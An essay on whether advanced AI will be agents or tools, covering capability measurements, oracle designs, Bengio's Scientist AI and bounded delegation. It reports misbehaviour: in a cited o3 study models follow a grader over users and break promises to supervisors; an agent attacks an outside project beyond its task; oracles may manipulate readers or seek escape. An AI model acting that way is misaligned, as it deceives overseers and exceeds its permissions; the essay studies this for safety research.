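The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then runs an agent on the same tasks (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that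 long.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates rather than measurements.

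A horizon of a week does not mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. METR says its tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and that its human testers know as little about the project as a new hire would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that the company figures were only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

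Agents do worst where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

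These results support Branwen's arguments mainly for work that a computer can check. Automatic tests give reinforcement learning plenty of feedback and let a company do without a human reviewer. When results take years to appear or people disagree about what counts as success, as in choosing a tax policy or a new direction for research, agents have less to learn from and a reviewer is harder to replace.

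Better models can also make their users more productive. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two models to speed up a program that trains AI. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

Evidence from inside the companies is harder to judge. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research and development.

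Some very successful AI systems remain tools. Genewein and colleagues name AlphaFold as superhuman in its one domain, and scientists decide what to do with its predictions. A protein's chemical sequence fully specifies the question, so AlphaFold would gain little from being able to act while answering it. Agents can also call such programs, so the spread of agents need not reduce their use. Branwen's essay links to a dissenting view, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents.

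Genewein and colleagues accept that an AI could in theory reach superhuman ability without being an agent. They still expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous because human oversight is slow and expensive, but this forecast depends on incentives that can change.

### If law or liability changes the incentives

Branwen grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in places, but says "the pressure will always be there". Liability could reduce that pressure considerably. In the earlier calculation, a $2 check was worth making if an error would cost more than $4,000. A company that pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes would skip the check unless the harm exceeded $40,000. If it had to pay in full, as Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, the threshold would return to $4,000. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*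 also relies partly on pricing liability properly to keep people in control.

Aviation suggests that such arrangements can last. Branwen doubts that human pilots still make airliners safer on balance, yet airlines continue to employ them. Military competition is harder to restrain, because no court can hold a rival army liable for its mistakes. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and how the Pentagon gradually moved towards weapons whose actions people would audit only afterwards. Genewein and colleagues warn that competition between states could override safety rules more generally, although they also think a large, visible accident could make further development politically impossible.

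The argument from intelligence does not depend on incentives, so it would still hold if the law changed. But it supports only the claim that limiting agents has a drawback. Legislators could let developers train systems by reinforcement learning in simulations and still require a person to approve what those systems do in the world. This would hinder protein shape prediction only a little, but it would hinder robotics much more, because simulations there leave out a good deal. Anyone with access to a capable model could add the loop, so enforcement would remain a problem whatever the incentives were.

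### What became of Karnofsky's prediction

Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". For about a decade, his view looked more accurate than that of critics who expected any very capable AI to be an agent. Language models acquired broad abilities by predicting text, and the first popular chatbots did nothing until someone asked them a question.

Companies then set out to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superhuman AI, collects announcements from that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected agents to "join the workforce", and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". The page attributes the change to user demand and investor enthusiasm, and argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents,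 whatever their developers intend.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can keep calculation separate from execution, and they can still make most agents wait for approval. But he was wrong to think that few people would want to connect the two. In programming, the field where agents work best, the software now acts by default, and users who want only a tool have to change the settings.

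## Whether an AI that only answers can be kept free of goals

People act on what they read, so an AI's answers also change the world. Karnofsky expected a tool to be safe because it only displays results. But if training rewards a system for what happens after someone reads its answer, the system may learn to choose answers for their effect on the reader, which would make it an agent whose only actions are pieces of text.

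### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, raised this worry in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He objected that Karnofsky's sketch of a program that reports the best action did not explain four hard parts: understanding the user, predicting consequences, searching for plans and explaining the result. No program can try every plan, for example, so the plan it reports depends partly on which plans are easy to find.

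Yudkowsky worried most about how such an AI would explain its answers. The chess program Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of move sequences. Nobody can read that, so the designers need a rule for selecting what to tell the user. Suppose they score explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs are afterwards. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the answer true and removes the disease at no cost. Scoring only the outcome would allow false statements whenever they led to good results, and scoring the user's happiness would favour persuading the user to take drugs.

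These failures all require a program that models its reader and searches for the answer whose effect scores highest, which Google Maps doesn't do. Yudkowsky accepted that no particular failure was certain and that an oracle might be the best design. But he thought that telling an AI only to make suggestions was "just more English" until someone turned it into mathematics. The safety of an oracle would then depend on exactly what its designers score.

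### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle rewarded for answers that come true may choose wording that makes them come true, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. For example, depositors rush to withdraw their money from a bank when they expect others to do the same. Suppose a regulator publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run this month. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is higher, many of them withdraw and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would therefore both be right.

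Scoring the forecasts for accuracy would not favour the calmer one. A common penalty is the squared error, (q − X)², where q is the forecast and X is 1 if a run happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the forecast equals the true probability p, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both forecasts. If an alarming forecast of 99% made a run 99% likely, its average penalty would be only 0.0099. A system that searched for the lowest penalty would publish that forecast and cause the run, simply because a panic is easier to predict than calm.

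People usually want a warning to prompt action that averts the danger. If a forecast of a bank run leads the central bank to lend the bank money and the run is averted, the forecast will look wrong. Training an AI on such outcomes would penalise its most useful warnings.

### An oracle scored on answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed scoring an oracle so that readers' reactions to its answers don't affect its score. The paper assumed a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its strongest goal is to escape, and it can find at least one answer that would get people to release it.

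In their design, the oracle normally shuts down with no reward before anyone sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which means that its average is highest when a forecaster reports what they expect. The oracle can't gain reward by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is to report the value it expects if nobody sees the answer. In the bank example, that is the chance of a run when the regulator publishes no forecast.

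*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by diagramming which events affect which. Events in the actual world no longer affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, showing investors the prediction raised its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The design worked as intended, but the forecast accurately told users only what would have happened if they had not seen it.

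A prediction made as if no one will read it may be what a government needs for a warning, since the government wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. Comparing policies is harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The same would apply to a tax reform. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if 1% are hidden, 10,000 questions give it 100 answers to learn from. When an answer is hidden, people can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the AI's planning model, so real users always get theirs.

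Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as yes and no. This makes escape unlikely, but people read every answer, so a prediction that a share price will rise can still make it rise. Safe answers may also become dangerous when combined. If five bits is the longest message known to be safe, two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer could together produce a dangerous one, unless someone can check the first half before asking for the second.

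Both designs assume that an oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. But a trained network might learn some other aim that also earned high rewards during training.

### Reinforcement learning and the grader

One such aim is to get a high score from the grader, the automatic process that evaluates a model's work. This aim is hard to detect because a model that has it behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

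The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, took four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made pairs of copies and trained each on about 9,200 invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. A model that changes its style to match what the grader supposedly rewards, even against the users' wishes, is following the grader.

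Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set those three against one another, so it is unlikely that the later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

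| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% was close to its normal behaviour. The 9% shows that it could keep a promise, and mostly did when honesty appeared to earn the reward. A second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports, produced similar results.

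Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model preferred the grader's style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

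The rise during o3's training, however, was clear in only two of the four main coding evaluations and weaker in the others. The rates also come from unfinished versions of a model without safety training, so they do not measure the behavior of products that people use.

The models in these tests wrote code and used tools, but a system that only gives advice could learn the same behaviour. If raters reward analysis for looking convincing, training may favour that over accuracy. More training examples would not necessarily help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that does what its developers intend.

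### How Scientist AI works

Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero, wants to train a predictor without any such reward. He and his co-authors first proposed this predictor, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, compares the predictor to the laws of physics, because gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree.

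*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The core of the design is a neural network, the Predictor, that takes a question of the form "how likely is y, given x?" and returns a probability.

Before training, a program rewrites the data. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said it and when. For example, the program would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. The record is true even though the claim is false. The program treats moral claims such as "torture is wrong" in the same way.

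An ordinary language model learns to continue text as its writers would and may pick up their aims along with their style. The Predictor should learn only that people write such text. This depends heavily on the program that rewrites the text, but Bengio and colleagues specify what that program must achieve without providing an algorithm.

For each record that someone claimed X, training adds a hidden variable, "X is true", which nobody has observed directly. The Predictor has to estimate its probability as part of explaining why the person made the claim. Suppose that a bank's chair says the bank is solvent, and that the probability of this was 80% beforehand. A chair might say so 99% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

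(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81.

The statement is barely evidence. An independent auditor might say the same thing 95% of the time if it were true but only 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the auditor would raise the probability that it is true to 97%.

The 80% is a prior, the probability before considering the evidence, and the results are Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities after taking it into account. Scientist AI starts with a prior, P₀, over all the causal explanations of the world that a program could express, and this prior might favour shorter ones. The evidence is a fixed set of n records, Dₙ, and the target is the posterior Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ). No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so training adjusts the Predictor, Q, to approximate it. The training penalty is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. Bengio and colleagues call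 such a predictor honest because only the prior and the evidence determine its answers, although it can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

Training must also have consequence invariance, meaning that it never selects a model for the effects its answers have on the world. The data stay fixed during a training run. Developers must not reward the Predictor for events that follow its answers, or choose between saved versions by how they performed after release. If they later observe what an answer caused, they can add the observation to the data for a new run. The Predictor can still estimate whether publishing a forecast would start a bank run, but training does not reward it for starting or preventing one.

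The mathematical definition uses symmetry. If two futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped throughout the questions the Predictor answers, training must treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it would the original. It could not do so if it rewarded one of the futures. Bengio and colleagues imagine a counter that moves left or right along a line and is nudged by published forecasts. The symmetry between left and right rules out a Predictor that steers the counter to +5 from both sides, but not one that steers it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist for the outcomes that matter. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

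For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the bank has enough cash to repay a fifth of its depositors". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. Today's language models also write out reasoning before they answer, but in this system every statement has a probability that must be consistent with the others. People can read the statements to see what the answer was based on.

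A scaffold then decides what to release. In the bank example, it looks for forecasts that would still be correct after publication and finds both 10% and 90%. It chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast less likely to cause harm, and so it publishes 10%. This still influences the depositors, but people can read the reason for the choice in the code, which would be hard to do if the network had made the choice internally.

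The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to compare the chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. This assumes that silence is safe, which may not be true when a regulator urgently needs a warning. The paper acknowledges that such cases need a separate analysis.

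### The safety bound

Training involves chance, for example in the network's random starting values, so separate runs produce different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability that a run produces a dangerous one. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after passing through the guardrail, raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with complete silence. Their central result is

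P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors depend on sorting Predictors into bands by training penalty, so that Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks still have their random starting values. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors in any band.

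After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and that training makes dangerous ones up to 1,000 times more common. The chance of getting a dangerous one is then at most 10⁻⁹ × 10³, or one in a million. If training could make them 100 million times more common, that upper limit would be 10%. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. The safety case therefore depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

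They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous moments for each user. If each of these errors occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

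Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale. It assumes that errors are independent, which their theorem does not, and it could be very different without that assumption. Errors in a neural network can share a cause, such as a tendency to treat flattery as harmless. If that one tendency produced all 10,000 errors and 1% of Predictors had it, the dangerous share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect such a systematic error to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned and so raise its training penalty. But that would only move the Predictor into another band, and R_shell is the dangerous share in the worst band. A refined version of the bound helps because it gives less weight to bands where training seldom ends.

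The factor C_bad should be small because consequence invariance removes any signal that would lead training towards dangerous Predictors. They could become more common only if danger happened to correlate with something training responds to. This argument is plausible, but the theorem only assumes that C_bad has a finite limit.

The safety case also depends on the prior and the data being neutral, and on the guardrail keeping the total risk low enough even when it uses the exact posterior. Checking each answer separately does not ensure that the total risk stays low. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The definition of danger also relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, so it misses hazards that the data do not reveal.

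Researchers could test the claim about R_shell by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim, but finding none would support it only weakly, because a search of a few thousand networks would almost certainly miss something that occurs once in a billion.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Even if training never rewards a goal, the network might develop one. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader argued that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of lasting goals could then arise wherever its model of the world differed from reality. The forum essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design would suffer the same alignment failures as agents.

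Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal could cause the harms they consider only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and their bound covers such patterns whatever their cause. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. The argument from the bound is only as strong as the case that R_shell is small. It also requires enough training questions about harm, because otherwise a Predictor that was wrong only about harm might incur almost no penalty.

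A related problem is that a model may represent information internally that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Evidence of this problem in a current model comes from an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

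Scientist AI partly addresses this problem. Because the same language describes hidden and observed variables, a user can ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X. The Explainer must also state its reasons in words, and the training penalty rises if the probabilities of those reasons are inconsistent. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could hold knowledge that its statements cannot express. They again rely on the bound, arguing that such knowledge would be dangerous only if it led to coordinated errors.

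Gwern Branwen's argument that agents will outcompete tools also applies to Scientist AI. In an April 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin asked Bengio about demand for the design. Bengio answered that it can use the same kinds of networks and most of the same data as today's models. He also thinks it might reason better, because a model that learns what causes what should handle unfamiliar situations better. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too absorbed in competing to try a different method.

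Bengio also hopes to build an agent from the Predictor by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely. Such an agent might satisfy customers, but it would no longer be tool AI, and the 2026 bound does not cover it. The Predictor could be used sooner as a guardrail for other companies' agents, since blocking a harmful action requires only a prediction that it will do harm.

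The design could also arrive too late to matter. To keep the mathematical guarantees, developers must train the Predictor from scratch, and Bengio expects that training one that could match the best models would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Bengio did not claim that LawZero would finish in time. He argued that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, and that relying entirely on companies' efforts to patch their current systems would be foolish. That is a good reason to fund the work even though it may not be ready in time.

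### What the safety case leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the safety case as "not an absolute guarantee". The safety case covers only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, not the risk that people use honest predictions to do harm. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group is more likely to seize power with AI than people are to lose control of AI.

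The safety case also does not cover errors that do not come from a hidden goal. A Predictor with too little data or computing power could misjudge a bank's solvency, and a regulator who trusted it would make the wrong decision. The argument does not apply if someone has engineered the prior or selected the records so that even the exact posterior leads to harm. Bengio and colleagues also exclude agents built on top of the Predictor and leave open what happens when several Predictors interact.

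The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero's research page includes an experimental study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but that study does not test Scientist AI. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero planned two lines of work. It would train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It would also adapt existing open models, which would lose the guarantees but could quickly show whether the method makes models more honest without making them less capable.

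The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could provide a further test. Researchers could train two copies of a small Predictor on documents that describe graders with opposite preferences, then ask both copies questions unrelated to graders. If each copy's probabilities moved towards what its documents say graders reward, the design would have failed to prevent the habit it is meant to prevent.

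## Bounded delegation and where a legal line could fall

Yoshua Bengio argues that Scientist AI would be safe because it would have no goals. Other researchers would let AI systems pursue goals, but only within limits that people set in advance. Under this arrangement, called bounded delegation, an agent does routine work alone and asks a person before doing anything that could cause serious harm. This restricts AI less than limiting it to a tool would, because the agent can spend money, change records or send messages on its own within its limits.

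### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the assumption that very advanced AI would resemble a single mind with its own goals. Companies build AI systems to perform services, such as translating text or designing circuits. Drexler expected these services to multiply until they covered almost every task, including the development of new services. Together they would provide general intelligence, and no single agent would need to have it.

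Suppose a manufacturer wants a more efficient motor. One service searches the technical literature, another proposes designs, a third simulates heat and stress, and a fourth estimates costs. Each has a defined task, a budget and a deadline, and stops after delivering its result. Engineers compare the designs and pick one. None of the services needs a goal as broad as the manufacturer's success.

Open-ended aims are risky because some intermediate steps are useful for almost any of them. More money, more computing power and protection from being switched off would help an agent whether its goal is to maximise profits indefinitely or to prove as many theorems as possible. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals make such steps useful but argues that bounded goals need not. For example, a service given an hour and $20 to translate a manual would gain little from taking over a data centre.

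This picture can still apply to today's language models, even though one model can translate, write code and discuss medicine. Drexler separates what a system knows from what it has to do. A translator, for example, benefits from broad knowledge of the world but can have translation as its only task. A general model can likewise provide a narrow service if the scaffold around it gives it one task at a time and restricts what it can access.

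Drexler also answers Gwern Branwen's argument that competition will remove people from the loop. Speed favours automation in tactical decisions, such as how to respond to a cyberattack within seconds. Strategic decisions, such as whether to enter a new market, are much less urgent. If a project lasts six months, a company loses almost nothing by spending a day choosing among the options its AI systems have prepared.

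Drexler acknowledges that services could help people build dangerous agents or give more power to people with bad intentions, and leaves open when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. Bounding a task also does not limit the means a system uses to complete it. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 only had to find one piece of data, but it attacked an outside software project. The limits have to cover what an agent can reach as well as what it is asked to do.

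### Control without restrictions on what people build

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for such limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades and left people in charge. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing and would focus on preventing capable systems from gaining power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings.

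Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Branwen that a person cannot approve everything. They expect such a reviewer either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe competitor. But they regard universal approval as one extreme and leaving safety entirely to the model's own judgement as the other. Engineers already use many methods in between:

- **Least privilege** gives a system only the access its task requires. An agent that books travel needs a calendar and a payment card with a limit, but not the payroll.
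- **Circuit breakers** halt operations when some measure passes a threshold. Regulators introduced new ones for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
- **Fail-safes** put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions.
- **Audits and monitoring** check a system before and during use, so that people can step in when its behaviour departs from what they expect.
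- **Reversible actions** let people undo mistakes they did not prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly adopt such controls out of self-interest, with regulation filling the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads on safety and has done well commercially. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. The example covers only four companies, including Tesla, but the explanation is plausible because a crash is easy to trace to the company responsible.

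They offer social media as a counterexample. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies have had little reason to make them safer, and regulators have been slow to act. Many uses of agents may resemble social media more than driving. If an agent that screens job applications wrongly rejects one good candidate in twenty, the employer and the candidates may never find out.

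### Grading autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation by level. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, bounded delegation most closely matches the fourth, in which the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments on it. It returns to the user only when it needs a password, is about to do something consequential or cannot get past an obstacle.

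At the fifth level, the user is an observer who can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise direct it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for material so complex that people would add more errors than they removed.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes another scale, shown below with an assessment of which levels a tool limit would allow. Bounded delegation begins at level A3.

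| Level | What the system may do | Compatible with a tool limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe | Yes |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose actions | Yes |
| A2 | Carry out a consequential action after outside approval | Yes, if a person gives the approval |
| A3 | Carry out consequential actions alone, within set limits | No |
| A4 | Do the same, and pass limited authority to other systems | No |

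A law based on such a scale would have to specify which scale it used. Lassiter and Bent list one in which AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and works only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and evidence that it never exceeds that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. The certificate would cover one combination of model, software and environment. If the developer gave the agent access to a database, for example, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

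To measure autonomy, testers would first run the agent with no help from a user. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5, or fully autonomous. Otherwise they would repeat the test with more and more help until it succeeded. An agent that always waits for approval would correctly fail the first round. An agent that asks a question but proceeds on its own assumptions if nobody answers might pass and count as level 5, even though it usually consults its user. The test shows how an agent behaves when its user is absent, which is when a limit on its autonomy matters most.

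### Approving five steps out of 200

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends matching approval to risk. Low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk actions need a person's confirmation, and high-risk actions need independent verification. Much of the risk depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An agent can edit a draft without asking because the previous version still exists, but it cannot take back an email to 10,000 customers.

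Requiring human approval for only the riskiest steps saves most of the time and money spent on supervision. In the earlier example of a 200-step task, checking every step added 400 minutes to 40 minutes of computing. If a person approves only five steps, this takes 10 minutes and the whole job takes 50. At $60 an hour, the checks cost $10 instead of $400.

The pressure Branwen describes would be weaker but would not disappear. With a model ten times as fast, the computing would take four minutes and the whole job 14, so dropping the last five checks would make the job three and a half times as fast. The calculation also assumes that someone is available to answer. If a request arrives at midnight, the agent may have to wait until morning.

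Developers can require fewer approvals by making more actions reversible. A program can move deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days, or hold payments for an hour before sending them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of agents. One had designed an agent so that everything it did could be undone. Others required confirmation before deletions, limited which software the agent could use, or stopped it after too many attempts.

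Twelve of the developers described trade-offs between using these limits to reduce risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 said that safeguards added to engineering costs. Most of the controls worked by removing some of the flexibility that had made an agent attractive. The developers also had few reliable ways to test whether the controls worked.

### Who decides which steps are risky

Selective approval works only if someone or something identifies the right five steps. If a classifier recognises a risky step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A company running 100 such jobs a day would let through about 25 risky steps without approval.

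False alarms also add to the person's work. If the same classifier wrongly flags 5% of the other 195 steps, the person gets about ten needless requests per job along with the five or so that matter. Checking them all would take almost half an hour, two-thirds of it wasted. A classifier that flags fewer steps would waste less time but miss more of the risky ones.

The agent is a poor choice to classify its own steps, even though it knows most about what it is about to do. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5's mistakes all favoured continuing with the task, and an agent with the same tendency would classify too many steps as routine. Feng and colleagues add that an agent whose aims differ from its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

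Users can list the risky actions beforehand, but they may not foresee what the agent will try. Kasneci and Kasneci would have the model only propose actions, while separate software decides whether to authorise them. A company might require approval for every deletion, every payment above $500 and every message to someone outside the company. Such rules are crude, since they would allow a $20 payment to a criminal. A second model could look for cases the rules miss, provided it can add approval requirements but not remove them.

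The rules also have to be in code that the agent cannot bypass. Lee and colleagues found that developers typically wrote their rules into the agent's instructions, and eight of the 35 worried that the agent would break them. One said such constraints were "not really constraints". Code that blocks large payments until a person approves them gives much better protection than an instruction to ask first.

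### When harmless steps add up

Even a perfect classifier of single steps would miss harm that comes from combining them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to deceive a company's employees. In separate requests, the attacker asks a model to gather public information from social media, identify people who have revealed a lot about themselves, and write them a persuasive email. A marketing department might make all three requests. Only the attacker's program contains the whole plan, so the model cannot detect it.

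For this reason, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend judging the whole sequence of actions. The simplest way is to cap the total. An agent that needs approval for payments above $500 could still make 200 payments of $490 without approval and spend $98,000. A total budget of $2,000 would block the fifth payment. Drexler's bounded services already include such a cap, because their budget and deadline apply to the whole task.

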